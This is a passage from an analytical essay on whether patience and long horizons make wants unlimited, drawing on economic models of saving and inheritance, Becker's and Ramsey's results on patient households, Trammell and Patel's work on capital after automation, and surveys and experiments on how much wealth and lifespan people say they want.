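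Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *Limits to Value*, argue that the reachable universe is finite and that ethical decisions need not deal with infinities. Steady growth in physical resources cannot last long on a cosmic timescale. At 3 percent a year, resources would multiply by about 10¹²⁸ in ten thousand years, but the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Someone who plans for a few centuries can therefore reasonably hope that growth will keep meeting her yearly wants, but someone who plans for as long as the stars last must divide a fixed store, like the villagers with their coal.

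## One unlimited want among many limited ones

People want many things at once, and some of these wants are satisfied long before others. Suppose the gardener wants food, friends, a comfortable house and one good garden. A finite sum can buy her nearly all of that. She also has a weak desire, like the collector's, to own more gardens, and each additional one would please her as much as the last. According to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable.

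### When a weak want takes over

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains how a weak want can come to take most of a person's money. People spend first on whatever adds the most value per pound. Further spending on wants that fill up quickly soon adds little, so people move their spending to wants that fill up slowly. A rich enough person ends up spending almost everything on the want that fills up most slowly.

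Let $x$ be what the gardener spends on her ordinary wants and $y$ what she spends on extra gardens, both in units of £10,000. Suppose the value she gets, in points, is

$$V=1000\left(1-e^{-x/10}\right)+0.001y$$

An extra unit spent on ordinary wants adds $100e^{-x/10}$ points, while an extra unit spent on gardens always adds 0.001. At first, ordinary wants add 100,000 times as much per unit, so she spends nothing on extra gardens. The two are equal when $x$ reaches about 115, which is £1.15 million spent on ordinary wants, and every further pound goes to gardens.

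By then her ordinary wants have given her 999.99 of a possible 1,000 points. Extra gardens would need another million units, or £10 billion, to add as much again. Until her wealth is near that level, most of what she values lies in her ordinary wants, and this makes her very careful about losing everything:

| Wealth | Share spent on extra gardens | Share of value from ordinary wants | Highest risk of ruin she would accept for a chance to double her wealth |
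|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 88% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| £1 billion | 99.9% | 91% | 8% |
| £10 billion | 99.99% | 50% | 33% |
| £1 trillion | Over 99.99% | 1% | 49.8% |

The collector's bet is double or nothing with a 51 percent chance of winning. The gardener would accept it only if she had more than about £245 billion, so she can keep acquiring gardens forever while refusing almost any gamble that endangers her house and dinner.

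She is less careful with money she can afford to lose. If she has £10 million and can keep £1.15 million safe, she will stake the rest on the collector's bet, because she is risking only gardens, whose value to her is linear.

A weak want also gives her little reason to work. If an evening at home is worth a tenth of a point to her, she would have to earn £1 million that evening for extra gardens to make up for losing it. She would gladly leave her investments to grow, since she gives up nothing by doing so, but she would turn down most jobs.

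### How a longer horizon moves the crossover

So far the gardener has spent her money straight away. Suppose she can instead put some of it into a fund that earns 3 percent a year and buys gardens $T$ years from now. If she does not discount, a unit in the fund adds $0.001\times1.03^T$ points, and she switches from ordinary wants to gardens at about $115-0.3T$ units. The switching point falls from £1.15 million to £860,000 with a horizon of one century, and to £560,000 with two.

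With a horizon of 390 years, each unit in the fund grows to about 100,000, and the formula implies that she should spend nothing on her ordinary wants. It is hard to believe anyone would do this. The formula probably undervalues necessities, since it makes even the first unit of food and shelter worth only about 100 points.

If the gardener discounted at 3 percent, the crossover would stay at £1.15 million whatever her horizon. A 3 percent chance each year of losing the fund would have nearly the same effect. Impatience and risk can therefore keep an unlimited want from affecting what someone does, and the argument's second premise is right about people who have such a want. (The same compound growth might let patient savers end up owning more of the world.) But the gardener also has to care about gardens she will never see. If she had no wish for extra gardens, she would have no reason to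 keep the fund, whatever her horizon.

### What the slowest want might be

Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the crossover because it seems to offer hope that wealth will make people generous. Most people are partly selfish and partly altruistic, and their selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner. Someone with even a weak wish to do good might therefore give away nearly everything once she was rich enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that spending would shift to whichever want is satisfied last, but doubt that this want would always be altruistic.

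A person might think 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. She might collect galaxies for their own sake, build more and more shrines to herself, or try to own more giant art installations than a rival. These wants are all coherent. Some of them need technology that does not exist, so people today may seem easier to satisfy than they are.

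A bargain people make while fairly poor could also be a misleading guide to how much they want. Forethought points out that such a bargain might give them most of what they want just by providing the goods they quickly have enough of. Once they are very rich, they would value further goods linearly and be much harder to satisfy.

The essay includes a rough guess about how common linear wants would be in a much richer and more technologically advanced society. The guess is that if one person in a hundred were altruistic, altruists would make up about a tenth of everyone with a roughly linear want of any kind. If all the altruists had linear wants, about one person in ten would have one. No data support the guess, but even its authors apparently do not expect everyone to be insatiable.

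### Status

Status is probably the most familiar of the wants that could outlast the rest. It is one of Keynes's relative needs, so other people's gains undo one's own. Suppose a woman has £200,000, the average where she lives, and wants to be richer than average. If everyone's wealth doubles, she has £400,000 but is still average. She may now have all the comfort she wants, but she still wants to get ahead of her neighbours as much as before.

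The value of her status can be written as $\beta(a-\bar a)$, where $a$ is her wealth and $\bar a$ is the average. As long as her wealth is average, another pound is worth $\beta'(0)$ to her, however rich everyone becomes. Akesaka, Mikami and Ono note in *Insatiable Wealth Preference* (2024) that several economists have used this assumption to explain why the desire for wealth might never fade.

One person's want for status can still be satisfied. Someone far ahead of everyone she compares herself with may gain little by moving further ahead. Her rivals renew the want by catching up, so it is more reliably open-ended for a whole society than for any one member. Patience does not help everyone satisfy it, since people can never all be above average at the same time.

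In choice experiments in Japan, Yamada, Sato and Nakamoto found that respondents were on average jealous of others' position, but that individual attitudes varied.

A concern for status doesn't always make people accumulate wealth, either. The economist Robert Frank argues that when one family spends more, it leaves others worse off, and that this may lead people to work too hard, spend too much and save too little. A family that competes through its house and car will have less in the bank. But estimates from the Japanese survey that Akesaka and colleagues used imply that, among households with large savings, those that cared about status spent less. The difference may depend on whether people compete over what they own or over what others can see them buy.

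### Why the rich save

The very rich are the people most likely to have passed the crossover. Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes's model of precautionary saving matched total American wealth, but Carroll (2000), using a very similar model in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found that the match came from two errors that cancelled out. Carroll's model gave the typical household too much wealth and the richest households far too little.

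Carroll then lowered pure time preference in the model from 3 percent a year to zero. The savers accumulated more, but still far less than the richest 1 percent of American households owned. This is unusually direct evidence on the argument's third premise. Perfectly patient people who saved only for their own later spending would not build fortunes of that size.

The richest households also did not noticeably run down their wealth in old age. Leaving it to children does not seem to be the main reason. In a 1992 survey, only 2 percent of the richest households called leaving an inheritance their most important reason for saving, and 4 percent put it among their top five. Almost none of the wealthy elderly people without children said they spent more than their income, although the surveys included few such people.

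Carroll's explanation is that the rich value wealth itself, or something that comes with it, such as power. In his model, a person divides her lifetime resources between consumption $c$ and wealth $w$ that she never spends, so as to maximise

$$-\frac{1}{c}+\ln(w+1)$$

For a person who consumes $c$ and keeps $w$, another unit of consumption is worth $1/c^2$ and another unit of wealth is worth $1/(w+1)$. If she has one unit or less, she consumes everything. With two units she keeps 35 percent, with ten she keeps 71 percent, and with a hundred she keeps 90 percent. The share approaches 100 percent as she gets richer.

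The value of extra wealth falls in this model too, but more slowly than the value of extra consumption, so a want can become dominant without being linear. It also need not be strong at first, and as Carroll puts it, "even a modest amount of greed will suffice". With these particular values, she would refuse to stake a large surplus on the collector's bet, so she accumulates endlessly without gambling like a maximiser. Such people may still become somewhat less averse to risk as they get richer, as Francis (2008) found in a fuller lifetime model with a taste for wealth.

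Carroll suspects that the rest of us would behave like the rich if we had their money. If so, many ordinary people may seem to have bounded goals only because they have never been rich enough for the want that is slowest to be satisfied to matter. That would be evidence against the rival view.

But rich people can accumulate wealth without wanting more of it. When press reports put Bill Gates's wealth at $40 billion, Carroll calculated that Gates would have had to spend more than $10 million a day to stop getting richer, assuming a 10 percent return. Someone that rich who had run out of things to buy and did not give the money away would keep getting richer even if he did not want to.

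Better evidence comes from people who gave something up to make more money. Carroll quotes a historian's account of Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept working. They may have loved the work, or the power. Carroll grants that the desires for power, status, philanthropy and the pleasure of doing a job well would all lead to much the same saving, so data on saving cannot be used to tell which of these desires is slowest to be satisfied.

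Akesaka and colleagues tried to find out whether people ever stop wanting more wealth. They compared Japanese households' spending per person with their financial assets in surveys between 2005 and 2019. If the value of another yen of savings fell towards zero, spending should keep rising as savings grow. Instead, spending levelled off, and they estimated that the value of further savings never falls below some positive amount.

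The result depends heavily on their assumptions. They set η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls, at 0.3 rather than estimating it, and checked values from 0.2 to 0.6. Insurance and tax data suggest values above 1. They also left out the richest 1 percent of households, because the survey did not record exact wealth above ¥100 million. The claim that the want never fades therefore extrapolates beyond the people they studied.

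### Saving at different incomes

Americans with higher incomes save a larger share of their income. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021), in *What explains the decline in r∗?*, compared people born in the same decade so that the rich would not appear to save more just because of their age. Between 1953 and 2019, the top tenth by income saved 21.1 percent of their income, the next 40 percent saved 8.1 percent and the bottom half saved 1.5 percent.

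This fits the idea that people save more once their other wants are mostly satisfied. It also fits two other explanations: patient people save more and become rich as a result, or poorer people have little left after paying for necessities. The top tenth still spent nearly four-fifths of their income on consumption and tax. If there is a crossover after which every further pound goes to wealth, most of them do not seem to be far beyond it.

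The pattern looks different when economists rank people by wealth. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021) found that, excluding capital gains, wealthy Norwegians saved no larger a share of their income than poorer ones. When capital gains were included, saving rates rose steeply with wealth. Mian and colleagues report that when Fagereng's team ranked households by income, saving rates ran from under 5 percent in the bottom half to over 30 percent at the very top. Van Langenhove also finds that capital gains make up most of the saving of the wealthy.

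Much of this accumulation may therefore come from people keeping shares and property that have risen in value. They may want to be even richer, or may have no use for the money from a sale. Surveys that ask people how much wealth they would ideally have may distinguish these motives better than saving rates can.

### What billionaires give away

If the slowest want were usually altruistic, we would expect the richest people to give away most of their spare money. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimated in August 2025 that billionaires owned about $16 trillion. A 5 percent return after inflation would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth. Billionaires gave about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6 percent of this assumed income. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that richer people in general do not seem to give a noticeably larger share than others.

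The paper treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly raise the share that people give. It is some evidence against the hopeful version of the crossover argument, because billionaires can already buy almost any ordinary comfort. It is much weaker evidence on whether billionaires are insatiable, because it does not show what they want from the other 94 percent.

The 6 percent figure also depends on the assumed return, and would be 3 percent if the return were 10 percent. And a count of one year's gifts can miss people who plan to give later. Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, but a count taken while he was still building it would have missed most of his giving.

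## Whether the most patient end up owning everything

A large fortune usually takes a long time to grow, and its owner has to avoid spending it in the meantime. People who save steadily and never feel they have enough are therefore more likely to become very rich than people who stop at a comfortable income. Many of the very rich keep saving long after they could buy any ordinary comfort, so someone who studied only them might conclude that patience makes people insatiable, even if it doesn't.

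The argument's third premise is that a person who became patient and far-sighted would pursue more without limit. A separate claim is that patient savers gradually come to hold most of a population's wealth, whatever patience does to anyone's wants. This second claim could be true even if the premise is false, just as professional basketball teams are full of tall people even though basketball does not make people taller.

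### Two classes of family

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving with a conjecture about families that live forever and discount future utility at constant rates that differ between families. If the interest rate is 4 percent, a family that discounts at 3 percent gains by waiting, so it saves and its spending rises over time. A family that discounts at 5 percent would rather spend now, so it uses up its savings and then borrows until its income after interest is just enough to keep it alive. Ramsey concluded that the economy would settle down only once it had split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

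He assumed here that every family could reach the highest conceivable utility on a finite income. Suppose that this requires £5,000 a year, that subsistence requires £150, and that 10 families in 100 discount the future at less than the interest rate. Those 10 families receive £50,000 a year between them, and the other 90 receive £13,500. This is extreme inequality, but the rich families have all they want and so have no reason to increase it.

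The result depends on families caring about their descendants. Ramsey also described people who take no interest in their heirs and spend their savings on an annuity. The patient ones become richer than their neighbours for a time, but they leave no inheritance, so each generation starts work with no capital.

Becker (1980) proved a version of the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. According to Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, the model assumes a fixed number of households that live for ever, foresee all prices and discount at constant rates, with one more patient than all the rest. Nobody can borrow. Households always value more consumption, and each extra unit of capital raises output by less than the last. Becker proved that this economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital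 and everyone else lives on wages.

Suppose three households discount at 2, 3 and 4 percent, and capital returns 3.5 percent after wear and tear. The first two save while the third spends its savings. Capital accumulates, so its return falls. Once the return is below 3 percent, the second household would rather spend its savings too. The first keeps saving until the return reaches 2 percent, when it no longer gains by waiting. The first household would end up owning everything even if the second discounted at 2.01 percent, though that would probably take much longer.

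The winner's wealth is still finite. Suppose 100 households earn equal wages, capital receives a third of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If the most patient household discounts at 2 percent, it ends up with capital worth a little under five years of output. After paying to replace what wears out, it consumes about 15 times as much as each of the others. It would always like to consume more, but a 2 percent return is too low to make it consume less now in order to have more later.

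Becker's theorem does not show that an economy will ever reach this position. In versions of the model where time passes in steps, such as years, economists have found economies that cycle forever, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that if time is continuous, the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time. This result would not hold if households faced risk, because households like those Aiyagari studied keep a reserve even when the interest rate is below their rate of time preference.

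### How fast fortunes diverge

Suppose two families each have £1 million and no other income, and capital always returns 5 percent, however much people save. One family saves 80 percent of its income, so its wealth grows by 4 percent a year. The other saves 20 percent, so its wealth grows by 1 percent.

| | Start | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 80% | £1 million | £50.5 million | £129 billion |
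| Saves 20% | £1 million | £2.7 million | £19.8 million |
| Ratio | 1 | 19 | 6,500 |

The thriftier family spends £10,000 in the first year, while the other spends £40,000. After about 47 years, the thriftier family is so much richer than the other that it also spends more.

A difference in patience could explain the different saving rates. The formula for saving at a constant return implies that a family with η = 1 would save 80 percent of its income if it discounts at 1 percent, and 20 percent if it discounts at 4 percent. Two families that do not discount at all would save these same shares if η were 1.25 for one and 5 for the other. They are equally patient, but extra consumption loses its value much faster for the second. A researcher who saw only the families' fortunes could not tell whether they differed in patience or in what they wanted.

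Now suppose the thriftier family never wants to spend more than £100,000 a year. It saves 80 percent of its income until it has £2 million, which takes about 18 years, and then spends everything it earns. The other family still saves a fifth of its income, so it overtakes the first after about 70 years and is ten times as rich after 300 years.

Patience alone is therefore not enough for a family to end up owning everything. The family also needs a goal that more wealth always serves, or some other reason to keep saving. A patient family that is satisfied with what it has will fall behind, so the largest fortunes will tend to belong to families that are never satisfied. This would happen even if patience did not change what anyone wanted.

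A patient family might also become more patient as it grows richer. In Hayashi (2019), *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, households can pay to become more patient. Those that start with enough patience and wealth invest more in patience and then save more, so their consumption keeps growing. Small initial differences between households can therefore become large. But a household that already had enough wealth for its goals would have little reason to pay for more patience.

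### Whether evolution rewards patience

If competition favours patient savers, we might expect natural selection to have made people very patient already. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out which time preferences selection would favour. He assumed that human time preferences had reached an equilibrium, where no mutation that changed them could spread.

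Suppose a mother can use some food now or invest it for her daughter's benefit a generation later. The daughter carries half her mother's genes. If the population is not growing and the daughter will then be the age her mother is now, selection favours investing only when the daughter gains more than twice what her mother gives up. The value of a benefit therefore halves with each generation, which is a discount rate of about 2 percent a year. Rogers predicted that the long-term real interest rate would be about the same, and that young adults would discount the future faster than their elders.

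On this theory, selection stops well short of perfect patience. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, accepted Rogers's basic insight but showed that the 2 percent figure does not follow, because it relies on a particular kind of transfer between generations and the solution Rogers assumed for that transfer need not arise. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias objected that ageing explains most discounting more simply, because people have less reason to save for themselves when they expect to be old. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) traces another reason for discounting to Irving Fisher, which is that a person may die before a later reward arrives.

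Organisations and cultures compete too, and they can outlive any person. In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that competition will eventually favour those that plan furthest ahead. He calls the time when these planners become dominant "Long View Day". Planning horizons have already lengthened in some ways. Predators plan over part of a chase, farmers learned to save grain for the winter and for spring planting, and modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years.

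Hanson thinks long-term plans have typically been poor, and guesses that a key problem is weak incentives and accountability for the people who make them. A planner may lose her career if her five-year plan fails, but she can retire before anyone finds out that her fifty-year plan was bad. He suggests improving the incentives for long-term forecasts with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He doubts that longer lives would be enough, since even an immortal could put the short run first. His forecast is plausible if competition lasts long enough, but he gives no date for it, and most of his examples show how hard long-term planning has been.

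### If returns did not fall

In Becker's model, falling returns limit how much the winner accumulates. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this limit could disappear. It builds on Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. Extra tools add little without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate more capital, its return falls and wages rise, usually by enough that the accumulation alone doesn't increase income inequality. They compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig enough wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income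 falls.

Full automation would change this. If machines could produce every good, or a close substitute for it, the economy could add machines without adding workers, and capital could keep most of its value as it accumulated. The two-family example would then describe the whole economy fairly well, with no rise in wages to help the second family catch up.

Even then, inequality would not have to grow for ever. Trammell and Patel say it would level off if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share of income and earned the same return. They suggest it would settle at a very high Gini coefficient of 0.95, compared with 0.42 for American incomes today, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. But they expect the gap to keep widening, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private firms that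 are closed to small savers. A steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent this, as could a rule making the rich spend a minimum share of their wealth each year.

A family that wastes its fortune today can earn some of it back by working, but a family that does so after full automation would probably never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to limit what their heirs can spend, for example through trusts.

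In their view, the future would belong to people who start out richest, save the most, invest in a particular way and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. They describe those who save the most as the most patient, but add "or act that way by saving a lot". This qualification matters because someone may save a lot without caring much about the future, if she likes being rich or has nothing else to spend money on.

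If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule come to own almost everything over time. The rule is to risk the share of wealth that gives the highest expected logarithm of wealth. For the garden collector's bet, which has a 51 percent chance of doubling the stake, that share is 2 percent each time. The collector stakes everything, so a single loss ruins her. Selection therefore favours one kind of maximiser-like behaviour, endless accumulation, but tends to eliminate the other, staking everything.

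### What could stop the winners

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital can grow without limit only under very demanding conditions. The return on the next machine must always cover its loss of value and pay savers for waiting, however many machines exist. Fast progress helps machines replace workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want another 3 percent for waiting, a machine has to earn at least 33 percent a year. If a shortage of land, energy or anything else ever pushes the return below that, accumulation stops.

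This is a strong objection to the claim that capital will grow forever and leave workers with almost none of total income. It is weaker against the claim about who will own the capital, because accumulation also stops in Becker's economy and the most patient household still owns everything.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks several unstated premises are unlikely to be true. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital, even though AI systems might be better at acquiring it. Governments would have to respect property claims of any size indefinitely and avoid large-scale redistribution. Any family that plans to grow rich over many centuries faces the same difficulty, with or without automation, because its fortune lasts only as long as other people are willing to recognise it.

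Zvi also asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. He says he would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death for himself or his loved ones, even if other people owned galaxies. If he then stopped accumulating because he had enough, his share of total wealth would shrink towards nothing as others continued. Making him more patient would not necessarily change this.

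### What the winners would want

None of these models includes the winning families' reasons for wanting wealth. One family might want to fund hospitals for ever, another to build more and more shrines to its founder, and another simply to be the richest. If they save and invest in the same way, they do equally well.

To build the largest fortune, a person needs an aim that allows for delay. A fund that treats patients this year grows more slowly than one that treats nobody until later. In the two-family example, a family that saved 99 percent of its income would have about 15 times as much after 300 years as the family that saved 80 percent. This favours people like Keynes's purposive man, who always saves his jam for another day, but also people who keep a fortune growing until they can use it well. The two may be hard to tell apart for centuries.

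Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the more hopeful possibility that altruists will win. People who care about everyone equally have more reason to save for later generations, and perhaps to have more children, so their values might spread if long views win. But the essay points out that someone can also refuse to discount her own future pleasures, or patiently devote a fortune to a misguided ideology. Hanson welcomes long views because people would no longer neglect the future, but he thinks they may fight over its direction. His companion post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, notes that altruists who plan for the distant future usually think they are unusual in caring about it, but they will have more rivals if competition rewards long views.

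There may also be too little time for this to happen. If patient savers started with 1 percent of all wealth, and everyone's wealth grew as in the two-family example, they would need about 157 years to own half. Forethought notes that the most important decisions might be made and become permanent before then, although people with long views could gain influence sooner by trading with people who care mainly about the present.

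## What people want when asked, and whether patient people want more

Competition between savers can determine who ends up rich without changing what anyone wants. To find out what people want, psychologists have asked them, and economists have compared the wealth of patient and impatient people. Neither method makes anyone more patient, so both test the argument's third premise only indirectly.

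### Choosing a prize

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey that Bain and Renata Bongiorno conducted with about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and considered how much money they would want in it. They then chose between imaginary lotteries that all had the same odds of winning. The survey used lotteries because large sums might have put some people off by making them think of long hours, risky investments or crime. The eight prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

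A larger prize involved no extra work, time or risk, so choosing a prize was like Moe choosing among five firm offers for his house. Impatience cannot easily explain why someone would choose a smaller prize.

In every country, only a minority chose $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that 32 percent of Americans and 8 percent of Chinese respondents chose it in the first sample, of roughly 2,000 people. In the second, of nearly 6,000, the share ranged from 11 percent in Russia to 39 percent in Indonesia. In most countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less.

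The most common answers were between $1 million and $10 million. Few people chose $1 billion, but many more chose $100 billion. This pattern seems to fit two groups, a majority who had a sum in mind and a minority who wanted as much as they could get, more than it fits one group whose wants vary smoothly.

Someone who wins a $10 million prize, expects to live another forty years and earns 3 percent after inflation could spend about $433,000 a year for the rest of her life. To spend that much forever, she would need about $14.4 million. If she extended her planning horizon without changing the life she wanted, she might choose the next prize up, $100 million, but she would still have no reason to want $100 billion.

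Bain found that younger people were more likely to choose the top prize, though the pattern was weaker in poorer countries. This is weak evidence that a longer horizon makes people insatiable. The young have more years to pay for, but at a 3 percent return, an income for sixty years costs less than twice as much as the same income for twenty, and $100 billion is ten thousand times $10 million. Young people may instead have larger ambitions or be less used to thinking about what money is for.

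The survey has some weaknesses as evidence for the rival view. It asked about the respondent's own ideal life, so someone might choose $10 million and still want to fund a thousand hospitals. People who chose the top prize were more likely than the rest to say they would use the money to help others, although Reynolds reports that most of them would still have used it for themselves. They ranked other people's welfare no higher among their values than the rest did. A respondent might also turn down $100 billion because she dreads the publicity, or because saying she wants it sounds greedy. Nobody was going to pay her, so she gave up no money by answering modestly.

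Choosing $100 billion does not prove an open-ended want either. People gave up nothing by choosing a larger prize, so someone unsure how much she needed could take the largest to be safe. The share who chose it is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would keep giving things up to get richer.

People also chose the top prize more often in countries that accept inequality more readily and put more emphasis on group life. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire* calls China an anomaly because it fits both descriptions, yet few people there wanted the maximum. If upbringing and surroundings affect how much people want, limited wants may be common without being a fixed part of human nature.

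### Whether new wants replace old ones

Asking people once about their ideal life cannot show whether they would want more after getting it. Someone might move into the house she had always wanted and start wanting a bigger one. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that this usually happens. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which people said which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The goods included a second car, a vacation home and foreign travel. In his analysis, people wanted about two more goods than they had, and the gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

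Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, went back to the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list. People with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie*, Bain criticizes Easterlin's studies for using narrow parts of the data, such as one age group in one year, and for sometimes using education as a stand-in for income.

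The list of ten goods has an obvious limitation, because someone who owns all ten may still want things that aren't on it. Bain and Bongiorno therefore also used broader questions from the same surveys. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and the share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. These questions help, but "a lot of money" is vague, and a person who does not want a lot may still want slightly more whenever she can get it.

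The paper was a preprint, and Bain says that journals rejected it because economists were defending an ideology. His account of the dispute is one-sided, but he reports that the editor of an economics journal told him very few economists believe in literal insatiability. That seems fair, since an economist can assume that another pound is nearly always worth something without thinking that people will make great efforts to get it. The third premise, however, requires people to keep making those efforts.

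Surveys of well-being seem to suggest that people want money without limit. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no income above which reported well-being stopped rising with income. Each doubling of income went with roughly the same increase in well-being. If money causes the increase, most of the people who chose $10 million in the lottery survey probably turned down something that would have been good for them. Slote's moderate person knowingly does the same. The surveys are therefore weaker evidence that people want money without limit than that more money would benefit them.

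### How long to live, and how happily

Money is only a means, and perhaps people are more ambitious about the things they want it for. In *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people to choose their ideal levels of several good things. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions. The second had about 5,650 in 27 countries, after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check.

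Participants rated their ideal health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Their average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did so for happiness.

These scales don't clearly show whether people's goals are open-ended. A score of 100 on the health scale meant "completely healthy", a state someone can reach and keep, so even people who chose the maximum wanted something bounded. The top of the happiness scale meant never being sad, so a participant who chose 80 might have wanted to be able to grieve for a friend but still have as much joy as possible at other times.

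The questions about intelligence and length of life had no upper limit. The average ideal IQ in the first study was about 123, on a scale where 100 is average. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, so we would expect someone with open-ended ambitions to ask for far more. Very few did, and only 0.3 percent wrote a number above 228, the highest score the researchers had found on record. Participants had seen a diagram that labelled 160 "exceptionally gifted", which may have kept their answers down. Some may also have worried about being unlike everyone they knew.

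Length of life is more relevant to the planning horizon. When participants assumed that they would age normally, the median answer was 90 years. When they imagined being able to take a pill that gave them eternal youth, the median rose to 120, and 29.3 percent wanted to live forever. Fear of decline therefore partly explains the lower first answer, but most people in this sample set a limit even when they would stay young.

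A person who wants 120 good years has a goal something like the villagers', with a limited number of winters to keep warm. Removing her impatience would make the later winters count fully but would not add any. She could also care about what happens after her death, which the question did not cover.

How seriously should we take answers about a magic pill? In countries that took part in both studies, the median answers were sometimes far apart:

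| Ideal length of life with eternal youth | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 150 | 150 |
| China | 199.5 | 120 |
| Japan | 100 | 100 |
| Peru | 150 | 500 |
| United States | 150 | 250 |

The 350-year increase in Peruvians' answers between the two studies probably overstates any change in how long they want to live. Each sample had only about 180 to 290 people per country, and many participants may have been answering the question for the first time. A person who writes "150" may mean only that she wants to live a good deal longer than usual, and she might well ask for more if she reached 150 in perfect health.

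The difference between cultures was more consistent. Hornsey and colleagues predicted more moderate ideals in countries with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist influence, because those traditions tend to treat good and bad as connected. In the second study, the average personal ideal was about 72 in those countries and 78 elsewhere. Participants in those countries also gave lower answers for length of life. They wrote in those answers themselves, so the tendency in some countries to avoid the ends of rating scales cannot explain why they were lower.

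Whether a person's wants are limited may depend a great deal on what the researcher asks about. Indonesia had the highest share of people who chose $100 billion, yet the median Indonesian in the second study wanted only 100 years of life with eternal youth.

### Working until tired

What people say they want may not predict when they stop working for it. Hsee and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, studied people who could earn more than they were able to use. Chicago Booth, the business school where Hsee teaches, explains the design in *Why You're Working Too Hard*. Outside the laboratory, a person who seems to earn too much may be saving for retirement, emergencies or her heirs. Hsee wanted to remove such reasons and see whether people still earned too much.

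A press account on ISKCON News describes a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, participants sat at a computer with a headset for five minutes and could listen to either pleasant music or harsh noise. Listening to the noise earned them chocolate, which they could eat in the second phase. Some earned it at a high rate and others at a low rate.

The high earners earned more chocolate than they could eat. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. They called this "mindless accumulation" and found that it made people less happy. The low earners earned less chocolate than they had predicted they could eat, although they listened to about as much noise as the high earners, according to a press report quoted by the user saving-10-years in *Mindless accumulation*, a thread on an early-retirement forum.

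Suppose that a participant can put up with 60 bursts of noise and would enjoy four chocolates. If she has to hear 5 bursts to earn each chocolate, she earns twelve and wastes eight. If she has to hear 30, she earns two, which is two fewer than she would enjoy. In both cases she stops because she is tired, so we can learn little from her behaviour about how much chocolate she wants.

This counts against both explanations of restraint. On the rival view, the high earner should stop at four chocolates because that is all she wants. On the argument's second premise, poor foresight should hold her back, but here it makes her work too much. She would take off the headset sooner if she kept in mind how little she was going to eat.

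Tiredness may also do little to limit how much the rich accumulate, since their investments can grow without any work from them. *The Retirement Game*, from the Association for Psychological Science, presents the experiment as a way to ask whether people might accumulate unthinkingly by default. If so, some people may have built large fortunes without an open-ended want or a far-sighted plan.

An experiment with five minutes of noise is weak evidence about how people behave over a career. Members of the forum pointed out that participants had little else to do with their time, and questioned the assumption that the noise was unpleasant. A worker who stays late misses dinner with her family, so she has much more reason than the participants did to notice that she has earned enough.

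### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best evidence on whether patient people end up with more comes from *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020). They invited 27,613 Danes born between 1973 and 1983 to an online experiment in February 2015, and 3,620 completed it. The researchers could look up each person's wealth in official records.

Participants divided ten blocks of points between an earlier and a later payment. In five of the choices, the earlier payment came after 8 weeks and the later one after 16. The ten blocks were worth about $38 in total, and waiting the extra eight weeks added 5 to 25 percent. A person's patience was measured as the average share of blocks they left for the later payment.

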